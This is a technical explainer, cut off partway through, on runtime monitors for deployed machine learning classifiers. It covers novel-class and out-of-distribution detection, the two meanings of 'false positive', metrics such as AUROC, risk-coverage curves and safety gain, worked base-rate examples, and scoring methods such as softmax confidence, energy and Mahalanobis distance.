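# Runtime monitors for machine learning: detecting novel classes and reducing false positives in deployed models

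## What a runtime monitor is and which errors it can catch

A runtime monitor is a component that runs beside a deployed machine learning model, called the *primary model*, and decides for each prediction whether the rest of the system should rely on it. The monitor either accepts a prediction or *flags* it, usually by computing a score and comparing it with a *threshold*. The share of predictions it accepts is its *coverage*. The monitor controls which predictions reach the rest of the system, such as a car's brakes or a doctor's screen, but it does not change the primary model or its outputs.

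Safety engineers also build monitors for machines that contain no machine learning. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a factory robot that must not hit people. Its monitor compares the robot's braking distance with the distance to any obstacle that a laser detects. No such simple rule exists for a camera image, because a pixel's brightness doesn't directly show whether a pedestrian is in the way. Only the primary model identifies pedestrians from the pixels, so the monitor has to check the primary model itself.

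### Why a classifier is wrong on every novel class

A traffic-sign classifier might have three classes: stop, give way and speed limit. Its last layer produces one raw score per class, and a function called softmax turns the scores into numbers that add up to 1, by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. A roadworks sign would belong to a *novel class*, one that occurs in use but that the classifier cannot output. If the raw scores for that sign were 6, 1 and 0, softmax would give "stop" a confidence of 99%. The classifier has no output for "none of these", so its answer would be wrong whatever the scores were.

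The 99% is a softmax score, which only compares the known classes with each other and doesn't measure the probability that the prediction is right. A roadworks sign that resembles a stop sign slightly more than it resembles the other two classes can therefore get a very high score. Ferreira and colleagues describe softmax as a normalisation step that wasn't designed to yield meaningful probabilities and often produces overconfident predictions.

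To add a fourth output for "none of these", the developer would need training examples of whatever will turn up, and for a novel class there are usually none. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) therefore assumes, like most recent work on monitors, that the developer has only the primary model's training set. The monitor has to learn from that set what a safe input looks like and flag the rest.

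### Three sources of error

Novel classes are the clearest case for a monitor, because it is always right to flag one. They are also common outside the laboratory. Ferreira and colleagues cite a model trained on Cityscapes, a well-known set of driving images, to label every pixel of a street scene. When a dog crosses the road, none of the model's classes fits the dog's pixels.

Known classes under changed conditions are harder to judge. For example, a stop sign may appear in fog, at night, or through a faulty camera. Researchers call this a *covariate shift*, in which the inputs look different but their correct labels stay the same. Ferreira and colleagues separate it from cases where the object itself is unusual, such as an overturned truck, or pedestrians in winter coats when the detector was trained only on people in summer clothes. Cleaning up the image or switching to a backup camera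 may help with fog, but it does not help with an overturned truck.

The primary model may still be right when conditions change. Guérin and colleagues brightened photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes. At the second brightness level, their network's accuracy had fallen by about 13%, but it still classified more than 80% of the images correctly. A monitor that flagged every image at that level would discard at least four correct predictions for each error it stopped.

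The remaining errors are mistakes on ordinary inputs, which resemble the training data but which the model still gets wrong. When Ferreira and colleagues wrote, the best classifier on ImageNet, the main benchmark of photographs, correctly classified close to 91% of test images. The roughly 9% it got wrong came from the same collection as the training images, so they had nothing foreign about them for a monitor to detect.

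The same wrong label at run time can have different causes. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, describe three failures of a sign detector in a car for the European market. A Chinese sign lies outside anything the engineers intended the car to handle. A rare European sign appears in too few training images for the model to learn it. A third sign had adequate data, but the developers tuned the training for the best overall score, and the model never learned it. Only the first failure depends on where someone drives the car. More images might fix the second, and different training might fix the third.

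Researchers differ on where this scheme should place malicious inputs, which an attacker has altered so that the model fails with high confidence. Ferreira and colleagues put them in a separate category, and Guérin and colleagues list them among the inputs that differ from the training data. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) counts them as errors on ordinary inputs, because the alteration is too small for a person to see.

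### Out of distribution, out of scope, out of the design domain

A runtime monitor might check any of three different boundaries, and much of the confusion in this literature comes from mixing them up.

An input is *out-of-distribution* (OOD) if it is unlike the data the primary model learned from. Formally, the region D_ID contains everything drawn from the same distribution as the training set, and a perfect OOD monitor flags every input outside it. But nobody can say where D_ID ends. Guérin and colleagues cite a result by Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun that, for data as high-dimensional as images, even ordinary test images almost never fall inside the region reachable by averaging training images. In practice, researchers declare the test set in-distribution and use another dataset, or a distorted copy of the test set, as OOD data.

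*Out-of-model-scope* (OMS) is a term that Guérin and colleagues introduced for what they consider the real target. Write f(x) for the primary model's answer on input x, and Ω(x) for the true answer. The scope of the model is the set of inputs on which it is right:

D_f = { x : f(x) = Ω(x) }

Every input outside D_f is OMS. The perfect monitor outputs 0 (accept) when x lies in D_f and 1 (flag) when it doesn't. D_f depends on the model f, so a retrained network or one with another architecture has a different scope and needs a different monitor, whereas D_ID depends only on the task and the training set. Nobody can map D_f completely for a system in use, because that would require the true answer for every possible input. On a labelled test set, it is easy to find which inputs lie in D_f by running the model and checking which answers are right.

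Even a perfect OOD monitor would therefore flag the brightened photographs that the network classifies correctly, and it would accept every error on an ordinary input, because ordinary inputs are by definition in distribution. The first mistake cannot happen with novel classes, since the model is never right on them. OOD detection is thus a sound goal if novel classes are the only concern, but it is only a proxy for reducing errors overall, and experiments are needed to measure how good a proxy it is.

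The third boundary, the *operational design domain* (ODD), comes from safety engineering. It is the set of conditions for which engineers designed a system. The term began in the car industry, where it covers the conditions under which an automated driving system should operate safely. The European aviation safety agency EASA applies it to a single machine learning component and includes restrictions on environment, geography and time of day. Dario and colleagues define an ODD for software that finds the runway in camera images during landing. The runway must have distinctive markings and be fully visible, in clear daylight. The aircraft must be inside a cone that reaches from 0.08 to 3 nautical miles from the runway and 4 degrees to either side, with further limits on angle of descent and attitude.

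Training data can fall outside the design domain. Dario and colleagues checked the public training set for this task against the cone and found that only 7,868 of its 12,212 images (64%) lay inside. They discarded the rest, which would otherwise have given the detector thousands of "in-distribution" images from conditions it was never meant for.

A design-domain check can be a simple rule on position or speed, which is attractive because engineers can verify and certify it. The check cannot detect errors the model makes inside the domain, and leaving the domain does not always lead to an error.

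Papers draw the boundaries between these terms differently. Dario and colleagues reserve "OOD" for inputs that are inside the design domain but unlike the training data. Hodge and colleagues use it for anything outside either boundary, and also for the gaps that training left in the model. Method names are also unreliable. Dario and colleagues reclassify most published "OOD detectors" as OMS monitors, arguing that they use the model's internal state or output and so cannot distinguish an unusual input from a model error on a normal one.

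### What a monitor can read

A monitor can take its evidence from four sources. *Other sensors* are the furthest from the model. In the landing example, satellite positioning and an inertial unit could give the monitor the aircraft's position without using the camera.

A monitor can also check the *input* itself, for example by comparing an image's noise or lighting with that of the training images. Another method uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. An autoencoder trained on the training set tends to reconstruct unfamiliar images badly, so the monitor flags images with a large reconstruction error. According to Ferreira and colleagues, simple signal statistics are good at finding sensor defects and bad weather but poor at finding novel classes. Input monitors are practical because they need no access to the primary model. For the same reason,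 they have trouble anticipating that particular model's mistakes, since two networks trained on the same data can learn different features.

*Hidden activations* are the numbers that the network's intermediate layers compute while producing an answer. They are the richest source because they show how this model processed this input. Choosing among them is difficult. Ferreira and colleagues find no agreed guidance on which layer to watch or how to summarise it, and the best choice varies between datasets. Reading them also takes time and memory. The monitor in *Detecting Neural Network Failures through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations* (2026) needs 5.2 megabytes of memory and 15 milliseconds per image, 13 of them to turn the activations into features. For a camera running at 30 frames a second, 15 milliseconds is nearly half the time between frames.

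The model's *output* takes the least computation to monitor. A monitor can set a threshold on the softmax confidence, or on a corrected version of it, or check whether successive outputs are consistent, for instance whether a detected object vanishes for one frame and then returns. Ferreira and colleagues report that confidence-based scores have shown promise at detecting novel classes but are worse at finding the model's actual errors.

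Developers can also build the monitor into the primary model and train the two together, so that the network learns when to decline to make a prediction. Any later change to the monitor then requires retraining both. Developers can add a separate monitor to a finished model, which is useful when they have downloaded an open-source model.

Ferreira and colleagues decline to rank these options. Papers evaluate them in different ways and report conflicting results. In an earlier benchmark, Ferreira found several methods unsatisfactory even though their original papers had reported good results.

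### What can follow a flag

A flag means only that the prediction should not be trusted, and the system's designers decide what happens next. The simplest response is for the system to give no answer, which is called abstention. It can instead pass the case to a person, as in work by Gurau and colleagues on robots that hand control to a human operator when the monitor predicts poor perception. Or it can switch to a simpler fallback component whose behaviour engineers can verify. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes a design of this type for autonomous vehicles, which pairs the machine learning layer with a verifiable safety layer and tolerates faults in the machine learning layer while the system runs.

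A more ambitious response is to replace the flagged prediction with a better one. Whether this is possible depends on the source of the error. If the input is a stop sign in fog, the correct label is among the classifier's outputs, and a cleaned-up image or a second camera might recover it. For a roadworks sign, none of the classifier's labels is correct. Ferreira and colleagues therefore advise against relying on a better estimate of the prediction when reacting to a novel class. Even then, the system can still adjust its actions to stay safe. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) starts with a controller that would be safe with perfect perception and seeks another that keeps the vehicle safe with the imperfect perception it has. A softer requirement is that the new controller should interfere as little as possible, because otherwise "always brake and stop" would be a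 solution.

As that requirement suggests, every response on this list has a drawback. A car that stops for every doubtful object is safe but nearly useless. Each flag reduces the system's *availability*, the engineering term for its readiness to deliver its service.

### Two meanings of "false positive"

Both the primary model and the monitor can be wrong, which gives four outcomes for each prediction:

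| | Monitor accepts | Monitor flags |
|---|---|---|
| Primary model is right | correct prediction, used | false warning |
| Primary model is wrong | missed error | justified flag |

A *false positive* here is an error in which the primary model predicts a runway, a tumour or a virus that is not there. A *false warning* is an error in which the monitor flags a correct prediction. Many papers use "false positive" for both. Guérin and colleagues use it for correct predictions that the monitor rejects. Dario and colleagues use it both for a box that the detector draws around something other than a runway and for a good image that the monitor rejects, and they distinguish the two only by a superscript.

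A stricter threshold removes more of the primary model's false positives but generally produces more false warnings from the monitor. "Fewer false positives" could therefore describe a monitor that flags more or one that flags less, depending on whether the phrase refers to the model's errors or the monitor's.

*Monitor precision*, the share of flags that are justified, depends on which errors count as justifying a flag. Suppose a monitor flags 100 predictions, of which 40 are for inputs from novel classes, 30 are errors on known classes and 30 are correct. Its precision is 70% if any error justifies a flag, but 40% if only a novel class does.

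### Single predictions and averages

In software companies, "monitoring" often refers instead to a dashboard that tracks a deployed model over days or weeks. The dashboard compares the distribution of recent inputs or outputs with an earlier one and alerts an engineer when they diverge, which practitioners call *drift*. If one sign in ten thousand is a novel class, the daily distribution barely changes and the dashboard raises no alert, but a monitor of single predictions has to catch that sign. However, a slow dimming of the camera can show in the average before any one image looks odd. Guérin and colleagues note that tracking the rate of OOD inputs over time could detect falling performance, and treat that as a separate problem from judging individual inputs.

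Neither approach can detect certain failures unless someone supplies the correct labels. If a change in the law gives an existing sign a new meaning, the images and the model's outputs stay the same and only the correct label changes, so nothing computed from the input and the model can reveal the error. Hodge and colleagues call this kind of change a *concept shift*.

*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 136 studies of monitoring, 100 from the academic literature and 36 from sources such as preprints, theses, company blogs and tool documentation. The tools mentioned most often were Grafana, Prometheus, Evidently and MLflow, which collect and display metrics. Model performance and data drift were among the aspects the studies monitored most, while novel inputs were among the reasons for monitoring that received little attention (5% or less).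 Nearly half the studies described monitoring that needs no correct labels at run time. This is useful because labels often arrive late or never, but the reviewers caution that a shift found without labels may not affect the model's accuracy.

These counts understate the work on single predictions because Naveed and colleagues excluded papers on large language models and papers that present only a technique for detecting drift or OOD inputs. Their figures describe complete monitoring systems better than they describe detection research.

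Of the 136 studies, 40 list improved accuracy as a benefit. The reviewers give the examples of detecting novel classes with high precision and "reducing false positives", but do not specify whether the false positives are the model's or the monitor's. Only 18 studies (13%) involved an industrial evaluation, a real project or research with practitioners. Another 72 relied on laboratory experiments, simulations and similar academic tests, and 32 proposed a solution without evaluating it.

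## How to measure the accuracy a monitor adds

The predictions a monitor accepts can be right more often than the primary model's predictions as a whole, even though the monitor doesn't correct any predictions. This gain in accuracy depends on three numbers: the primary model's error rate e on all inputs, the share f of predictions that the monitor flags, and the monitor's precision p, which is the share of flagged predictions that are wrong for any reason.

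Flagged errors make up a share pf of all inputs. That leaves e − pf errors among the accepted predictions, which are a share 1 − f of the total. The error rate on accepted inputs is therefore

(e − pf) / (1 − f)

Subtracting this from e gives the reduction in the error rate:

f(p − e) / (1 − f)

The error rate on accepted inputs falls only if p is greater than e. If a monitor flags predictions at random, errors are as common among the flagged predictions as among all predictions, so p equals e and the error rate on accepted inputs stays the same, however many predictions it flags. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), a study of software that identifies molecules from their mass spectra, therefore uses random rejection as its baseline.

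The condition p > e is easy to meet: it holds whenever the monitor flags a larger share of the wrong predictions than of the right ones. For example, suppose a model is right 99.9% of the time and its monitor flags 80% of its errors and 4% of its correct predictions. Because errors are so rare, only about 2% of the flags are justified. That is still about twenty times the base error rate, and accuracy on accepted inputs rises from 99.9% to 99.98%. Whether this gain is worth 50 false warnings for each error caught depends on how much disruption each flag causes.

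### The same monitor at two base rates

Suppose a classifier is 95% accurate on the classes it knows. Its monitor flags 80% of inputs from novel classes, 40% of the classifier's mistakes on known classes and 4% of its correct predictions. The table shows the results for 100,000 inputs, first with 10% of them from novel classes and then with 1%.

| | 10% novel | 1% novel |
|---|---|---|
| Novel inputs (always wrong) | 10,000 | 1,000 |
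| Mistakes on known classes | 4,500 | 4,950 |
| Correct predictions | 85,500 | 94,050 |
| Novel inputs flagged | 8,000 | 800 |
| Mistakes on known classes flagged | 1,800 | 1,980 |
| Correct predictions flagged (false warnings) | 3,420 | 3,762 |
| Coverage | 86.8% | 93.5% |
| Accuracy without the monitor | 85.5% | 94.05% |
| Accuracy on accepted inputs | 94.6% | 96.6% |
| Share of flags on any error | 74.1% | 42.5% |
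| Share of flags on novel inputs | 60.5% | 12.2% |

The monitor is equally good in both columns, but the *base rate* of novel inputs (how often they occur) differs. When novel inputs are ten times rarer, the monitor adds 2.6 points of accuracy instead of 9.1. A person checking the flags for new classes finds one in about every eight flags, down from three in five.

In a test set that is half novel, the same monitor would look far better. About 93% of its flags would be on novel inputs, and accuracy would rise by 32 points, from 47.5% to 79.9%. A precision figure or an accuracy gain therefore means little unless the report also states the mix of inputs. The three detection rates (80%, 40% and 4%) are more widely useful, because anyone can combine them with the mix they expect in use. But the rates may not hold if the new classes look more like the known ones than the novel classes in the test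 did.

### Abstaining or correcting

In the first column, the accepted predictions are 94.6% accurate, but the system gives only 82,080 correct answers, down from 85,500 without the monitor. Accuracy rose because the system gave fewer answers. This is useful if a wrong answer does more harm than no answer, as with a car that can hand control back to its driver in time, but not if every input needs an answer.

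To raise accuracy over all 100,000 inputs, somebody or something has to answer the flagged cases. If a person or a second model gets a share h of them right, total accuracy changes by

f(h + p − 1)

This is positive only if h exceeds 1 − p, the share of flagged cases that the primary model had right. With 10% novel inputs, the reviewer has to be right on more than 26% of flagged cases. That threshold rises to 57.5% with 1% novel inputs, so a careless reviewer could reduce accuracy.

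A perfect reviewer would bring total accuracy to 95.3% in the first column and 96.8% in the second. A second classifier with the same list of classes could not do as well, because it could not label the novel inputs correctly either. If it were right on every other flagged case, total accuracy in the first column would reach only 87.3%. So when a paper reports that a monitor "improves accuracy", it matters whether the figure covers only accepted inputs or all inputs and, if all, who or what answered the flagged ones.

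### Filtering the primary model's false positives

Some monitors check only positive predictions, such as the boxes that a detector draws around pedestrians. Let P be the primary model's own precision, the share of its detections that are real. If the monitor keeps a share t of the true detections and removes a share r of the false positives, the precision of what remains is

P′ = Pt / (Pt + (1 − P)(1 − r))

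The filter multiplies the model's recall (the share of real objects that the model finds) by t, because it can discard true detections but cannot add objects that the model missed.

If a detector has 80% precision and 90% recall, a monitor that keeps 95% of its true detections and removes half of its false positives raises precision to 88.4% and lowers recall to 85.5%. If the detector's precision were only 10%, as can happen when its target is rare, the same monitor would raise it to 17.4%, and more than four in five of the remaining detections would still be false.

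Precision improves whenever t is greater than 1 − r, that is, when the monitor keeps a larger share of the true detections than of the false ones. Removing half of the false positives therefore does not by itself show that a monitor improves accuracy. Discarding half of all detections at random would also remove half of the false positives, but it would halve recall and leave precision unchanged.

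For object detectors, both figures also depend on how closely a box must fit the object to count as a true detection. The usual measure of fit is the area that the predicted and real boxes share, divided by the total area they cover. Dario and colleagues require 0.7 for runways, while most applications use 0.5. A stricter requirement turns some true detections into false positives, even if the detector is unchanged.

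### Chow's rule and the price of a flag

Long before deep learning, Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) derived the best possible rule for trading off errors against rejections in a pattern recognition system that may decline to answer. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* credits that work with the cost-based model of rejection.

Suppose an error has a penalty of 1 and a rejection has a penalty of c. If the most probable class has probability q, the expected penalty for answering is 1 − q, so the system should answer when q is above 1 − c and reject otherwise. Raising c leads to fewer rejections and more errors, so varying c gives the full range of trade-offs between the two.

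*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) works through the rule for two classes with c = 0.2. The system answers only if one class has a probability above 0.8. Probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision, so the system only needs to determine whether the probability is above 0.8. With two classes, c also has to be below 0.5, because, as the survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) points out, random guessing has an average loss of 0.5. If rejecting had a higher loss than that, always answering would be better.

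Chow's rule is optimal if q is the true probability. Softmax scores often differ from the true probability, so a monitor that uses them, or any other score, in place of q is not guaranteed to be optimal.

His costs still give a useful test for any monitor. The average cost per input is e without the monitor, and with it becomes e − pf for the remaining errors plus cf for the flags, so the monitor is worth having only if p is greater than c. In the example with 10% novel inputs, this means a flag must cost less than 74% as much as an error. With 1% novel inputs, the limit is 42.5%. For most systems this is a harder condition than p > e, since few models are wrong as often as 42.5% of the time.

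### Measures that cover many thresholds

To compare scoring methods before choosing a threshold, researchers mostly use the *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For every possible threshold, the curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate. The true positive rate is the share of inputs the monitor accepts among those it should accept, and the false positive rate is the share it accepts among those it should flag. The area under the curve equals the probability that a randomly chosen input that should be accepted gets a better score than a randomly chosen input that should be flagged. Perfect separation gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5.

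The *false positive rate at 95% true positives*, or FPR@95, is one point on that curve. In OOD tests it is the share of OOD inputs that the monitor accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs. "False positive" therefore has a third meaning here, an OOD input that the monitor fails to flag. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) measured FPR@95 for 14 networks trained on ImageNet and found an average above 60% for common scores computed from the network's output. In the example with 1% novel inputs, a monitor with that rate would flag fewer than 400 of the 1,000 novel inputs, along with 4,950 inputs from known classes.

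AUROC and FPR@95 are computed from rates within each of the two groups a monitor should separate, so the base rate doesn't affect them. They are convenient for comparing methods on the same test but poor at predicting what share of flags will be justified in use. They also depend on what the two groups are, so two AUROC figures for the same monitor can measure different things. OOD papers separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones, while papers on error detection separate right predictions from wrong ones.

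The *risk-coverage curve* is more relevant to a system's owner. It plots the error rate on accepted inputs (selective risk) against coverage as the threshold changes. The monitor in the example gives one point on this curve, with 5.4% risk at 86.8% coverage. The area under the curve (AURC) is the average risk over all levels of coverage, so lower is better.

Researchers disagree about whether one number should combine the quality of the model with that of the monitor. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) argue in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* that it should. Some monitoring methods change how the classifier trains, and a method that made the classifier worse could add errors that are easy to detect, raising AUROC while making the system less reliable. They recommend AURC, the area under the risk-coverage curve, because it would register the extra errors.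 *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) takes the opposite view for comparing monitors, because a more accurate classifier gets a lower risk-coverage curve even if its monitor is no better. That study instead reports AUROC and the false positive rate at 80% true positives. Both criticisms are valid, so the right measure depends on whether the monitoring method changes the classifier. AUROC on errors isolates the monitor's contribution if the classifier is unchanged, but otherwise the comparison must include the classifier's accuracy.

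Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, show that AURC also gives too much weight to errors made with very high confidence. Such an error stays among the accepted predictions at almost every threshold, including those that accept only a few inputs, where a single error is a large share. They replace the error rate on accepted inputs with the share of *all* inputs that are both wrong and accepted, which is e − pf in the notation used here. They call this the generalized risk, and the area under its curve AUGRC. Across 13 confidence scores, switching to AUGRC substantially changed the rankings on five of six datasets. However, the generalized risk falls even when the monitor flags at random, because the system accepts fewer inputs, so a low value at a single threshold needs to be compared with the value for random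 flagging at the same coverage.

### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Safety engineers use a third set of measures, which come from Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*. In their simplest form, which Dario and colleagues apply to runway detection, the measures are shares of all inputs:

- *Safety gain* is the share that are wrong and flagged, or pf.
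- *Residual hazard* is the share that are wrong and accepted, or e − pf. This is the same quantity as the generalized risk.
- *Availability cost* is the share that are right and flagged, or (1 − p)f.

Safety gain plus residual hazard equals the base error rate e, and safety gain plus availability cost equals the flagged share f. In the example with 10% novel inputs, safety gain is 0.098, residual hazard is 0.047 and availability cost is 0.034.

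Random flagging also produces a positive safety gain, so a positive gain alone does not show that a monitor works. In the original paper, Guerin and colleagues changed the brightness of CIFAR-10 test images and compared two simple monitors, both meant as illustrations. The first used the classifier's hidden activations and had a safety gain of 0.074, a residual hazard of 0.251 and an availability cost of 0.154. It therefore flagged 22.8% of the images, and the classifier was wrong on 32.5% of those. The classifier was also wrong on 32.5% of all the images, so the monitor did no better than chance. The second monitor used an autoencoder and flagged 48.8% of the images with a precision of 37.7%. This lowered the error rate on accepted images from 32.4% to 27.3%, a real but modest improvement for rejecting almost half the images.

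The full definitions account for errors that have different consequences. An engineer assigns each outcome a safety value and a mission value, so reading "speed limit 30" as "speed limit 20" can count as a less serious error than reading "stop" as "speed limit 30". Safety gain is the average safety with the monitor minus the average without it. Residual hazard is how far the average safety with the monitor still falls below that of a system with perfect perception. Availability cost is the mission value lost by using the monitor.

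This made a large difference in a driving simulation. Guerin and colleagues ran a scene 53 times, with various image faults, in which a car had to brake for a pedestrian who stepped out between parked cars. The monitor looked excellent when scored frame by frame, with a safety gain of 0.187, a residual hazard of 0.060 and an availability cost of 0.065. By the formula above, accuracy on accepted frames rose from about 75% to 92%. When they counted accidents instead, the car hit the pedestrian in 15% of the runs without the monitor. The monitor prevented half of those accidents but eliminated 80% of the driving time, because any flag stopped the car and ended the run, even if it was a false warning early on.

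In a drone landing task, false warnings reduced the monitor's safety benefit. The monitor removed about 80% of the hazard when judged on whether it rejected unsafe landing sites, but about a third when judged on the site the drone finally chose, because rejecting a good site sometimes left the drone with no safe one. Neither effect shows up in accuracy on accepted inputs. Ferreira and colleagues therefore recommend evaluating monitors inside the systems that use them, for example by running the same simulated scenarios with and without the monitor.

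### How well OOD scores predict error detection

Most papers on novel classes report how well a monitor separates OOD inputs from familiar ones. Guérin and colleagues tested how well such results indicate a monitor's ability to catch errors. They paired each of three training image collections with nine OOD datasets: three of novel classes, three of altered images (brightness, blur and pixelation) and three of adversarial attacks. They used two network architectures for each of the 27 pairings, for a total of 54 scenarios.

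First they simulated a perfect OOD detector by using the true labels to flag every OOD image and nothing else. On the 18 scenarios with novel classes, the model had misclassified every image the detector flagged. But the detector's median recall of the model's errors was below 0.93, so in the median scenario it missed more than 7% of them, all on ordinary images. On altered images and attacks, recall was even lower, and many of the flagged images were ones the model had classified correctly.

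The figure of 0.93 is also misleadingly high, because it depends on the mix of inputs. A perfect novelty detector would catch 10,000 of the 14,500 errors (69%) in the worked example, where 10% of inputs are novel, but only 17% of errors if 1% of inputs were novel. Accuracy on accepted inputs would be 95% in both cases, because the detector would catch none of the classifier's mistakes on known classes. With 1% novel inputs, the imperfect monitor does better, at 96.6%, because it catches 40% of the mistakes on known classes, even though it misses a fifth of the novel inputs.

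Guérin and colleagues then compared six real monitors in pairs across the 54 scenarios, once by how well they detected OOD inputs and once by how well they detected errors, and the rankings differed. A monitor called Outside-the-Box, which checks whether hidden activations stay within ranges recorded in training, caught the largest share of errors by a clear margin, but not the largest share of OOD inputs. For the other five monitors, the comparison used the threshold with the best F1 score, a combined measure of precision and recall. Finding that threshold requires labelled examples of what to flag, which developers usually lack, so the test is better evidence of how the methods rank than of how well they perform in use.

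*ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) explains why such reversals happen. The researchers selected 637 classes that are truly absent from the standard ImageNet set and tested detectors on 13 networks. One score, the network's largest raw output, beat plain softmax confidence by 0.7 points of AUROC at detecting the new classes but was 2.8 points worse at detecting errors of any kind. The two scores ranked the novel images almost identically. The difference came from misclassified images of known classes, which the raw-output score rated higher. A novelty-detection test counts those images as ones the monitor should accept, so accepting the network's mistakes improves the monitor's result.

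The pattern also appears with radar images. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) applied an OOD method to radar image classifiers. The method labelled most images in one collection as outliers, yet the classifiers remained highly accurate on them. It labelled fewer images as outliers in a second collection, where the classifiers were less accurate. The study concluded that its OOD method was not a good proxy for whether a classifier gets an input wrong.

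### Why novelty detection still needs its own measurement

If a monitor is meant to reduce errors, it should be scored on whether it flags the model's errors. Out-of-distribution (OOD) samples are still useful in that test, because ordinary images alone leave out novel classes, which Guérin and colleagues note are rarely included in papers on error detection. They recommend adding OOD samples and counting a flag as justified when the model is wrong.

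Some systems also need to know which flagged inputs are novel. Yang and colleagues give data collection and continual learning as examples. A developer who wants to add new classes to a model has to find examples of them and separate these from the model's ordinary mistakes. The right response to a flag can also depend on whether the input is novel, as the limits of a second classifier showed above. The share of novel inputs in deployment is often unknown, so a separate detection rate for them lets a developer calculate the gain in accuracy for several plausible shares.

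Jaeger and colleagues propose removing misclassified known-class images from the test set when testing a monitor on new classes, so that its score doesn't depend on whether it accepts or flags those images.

*From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) uses two scores, one for how familiar the input is and one for how trustworthy the answer is, and accepts a prediction only if each score passes its own threshold. Every accepted OOD input counts as an error. The paper defines "coverage" as the share of known-class inputs accepted, which would be 94.2% in the first worked example instead of 86.8%. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, adding the best OOD score to softmax confidence raised the F1 score from 57.0 to 59.2 when the OOD images were very different from the training images, such as handwritten digits, and from 67.4 to 67.7 when they resembled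 the training images.

Two thresholds can never do worse than one in this comparison, because the evaluation uses the test labels to pick the best pair. Li, Sha and colleagues therefore also chose thresholds on one kind of OOD image and tested them on another. The pair reached an F1 score of 26.0, against 24.4 and 24.9 for the single scores. It would have reached 31.9 with thresholds chosen on the test images. Not knowing what the novel inputs would look like thus lowered the F1 score by about six points, several times the gain from adding the second score.

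## Scoring novelty from outputs and feature distances

Most monitors for novel classes compute a score from the last few steps of a trained classifier. The network condenses the input into a *feature vector* h, the activations of its second-to-last layer, which typically holds a few hundred to a few thousand numbers. The last layer computes a raw score, or *logit*, for each class i as z_i = w_i · h + b_i, where w_i is a list of learned weights and b_i is a constant. Softmax turns the logits into confidences. A monitor can compute its score from the features, the logits or the confidences, but each step discards some information.

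Most experiments below measure FPR@95, the share of novel inputs that a monitor accepts when it accepts 95% of inputs from known classes.

### Softmax confidence

The simplest score is the *maximum softmax probability*, the confidence of the predicted class:

max_i e^{z_i} / Σ_j e^{z_j}

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed the maximum softmax probability as a baseline. Their classifier of handwritten digits had an average confidence of 91% on images of random noise, but real digits usually scored even higher, and the AUROC for telling digits from noise was 0.90. The score also separated right from wrong predictions on known classes well, with an AUROC of 0.93 on CIFAR-10 and 0.87 on CIFAR-100.

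The main weakness of softmax confidence as a novelty score is that it depends only on the differences between logits. Suppose a three-class classifier gives one image the logits (6, 2, 1) and another the logits (3, −1, −2). Each of the second image's logits is lower by 3, so the differences are the same and both images get a confidence of about 0.976. If the classifier has learned to give familiar images high logits, the second image is more likely to be novel, but its confidence doesn't reflect this.

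### Energy

The *energy* score keeps the overall level of the logits. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, define it as

E = −log Σ_j e^{z_j}

and flag inputs with high energy. It is easier to work with −E, the "log-sum-exp" of the logits, which is higher for familiar inputs. It comes to 6.02 for the first image above and 3.02 for the second, so a threshold of 5 would accept one and flag the other. The logarithm of the softmax confidence equals the largest logit minus the log-sum-exp, which is about −0.02 for both images. The subtraction removes exactly the part that differs.

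Liu and colleagues report a CIFAR-10 classifier whose confidence was 1.0 on a familiar image and 0.99 on a photograph of a house number, while the log-sum-exp values were 11.19 and 7.11. They argue that training lowers the energy of the training images because it raises the logit of the correct class. This is only a tendency, since adding a constant to every logit leaves the training loss unchanged. Averaged over six OOD datasets, energy reduced the FPR@95 from 51% to 33%, but AUROC fell slightly on house numbers and from 0.885 to 0.852 on images of textures.

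Energy also differs from softmax confidence on ambiguous images. With logits of (6, 6, 1), two known classes are tied. Softmax confidence drops to 0.50, but the log-sum-exp rises to 6.70, so the image scores as more familiar than the one with logits (6, 2, 1). This is an advantage if the monitor only needs to detect novel images. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) notes that softmax confidence works less well when a classifier has many similar, overlapping classes, and finds that the largest logit alone works better on ImageNet. However, accepting ambiguous images is a drawback if the monitor is meant to catch all kinds of errors, which helps explain the reversal that Yang and colleagues found.

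Novel images can also get high logits because of a few very large activations in h. Sun, Guo and Li (2021), in *ReAct*, observed this in a network trained on ImageNet and replaced each activation h_j with min(h_j, c). They set the ceiling c so that 90% of activations on known-class data fell below it. Computing energy from the clipped features lowered the average FPR@95 from 58% to 31%. Classification accuracy fell from 75.1% to 73.8%, but a system can avoid this loss by using the clipped features only for the monitor. Setting c too low can make detection worse, and clipping at the 65th percentile raised the FPR@95 to 75%.

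### Distance to class means

Instead of using the logits, a monitor can check whether h lies near the features of any known class. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, compute the mean feature vector μ_c of each class, and one covariance matrix Σ for all classes, which records how far training features usually spread around their class means. The score is the squared *Mahalanobis distance* to the closest mean:

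min_c (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

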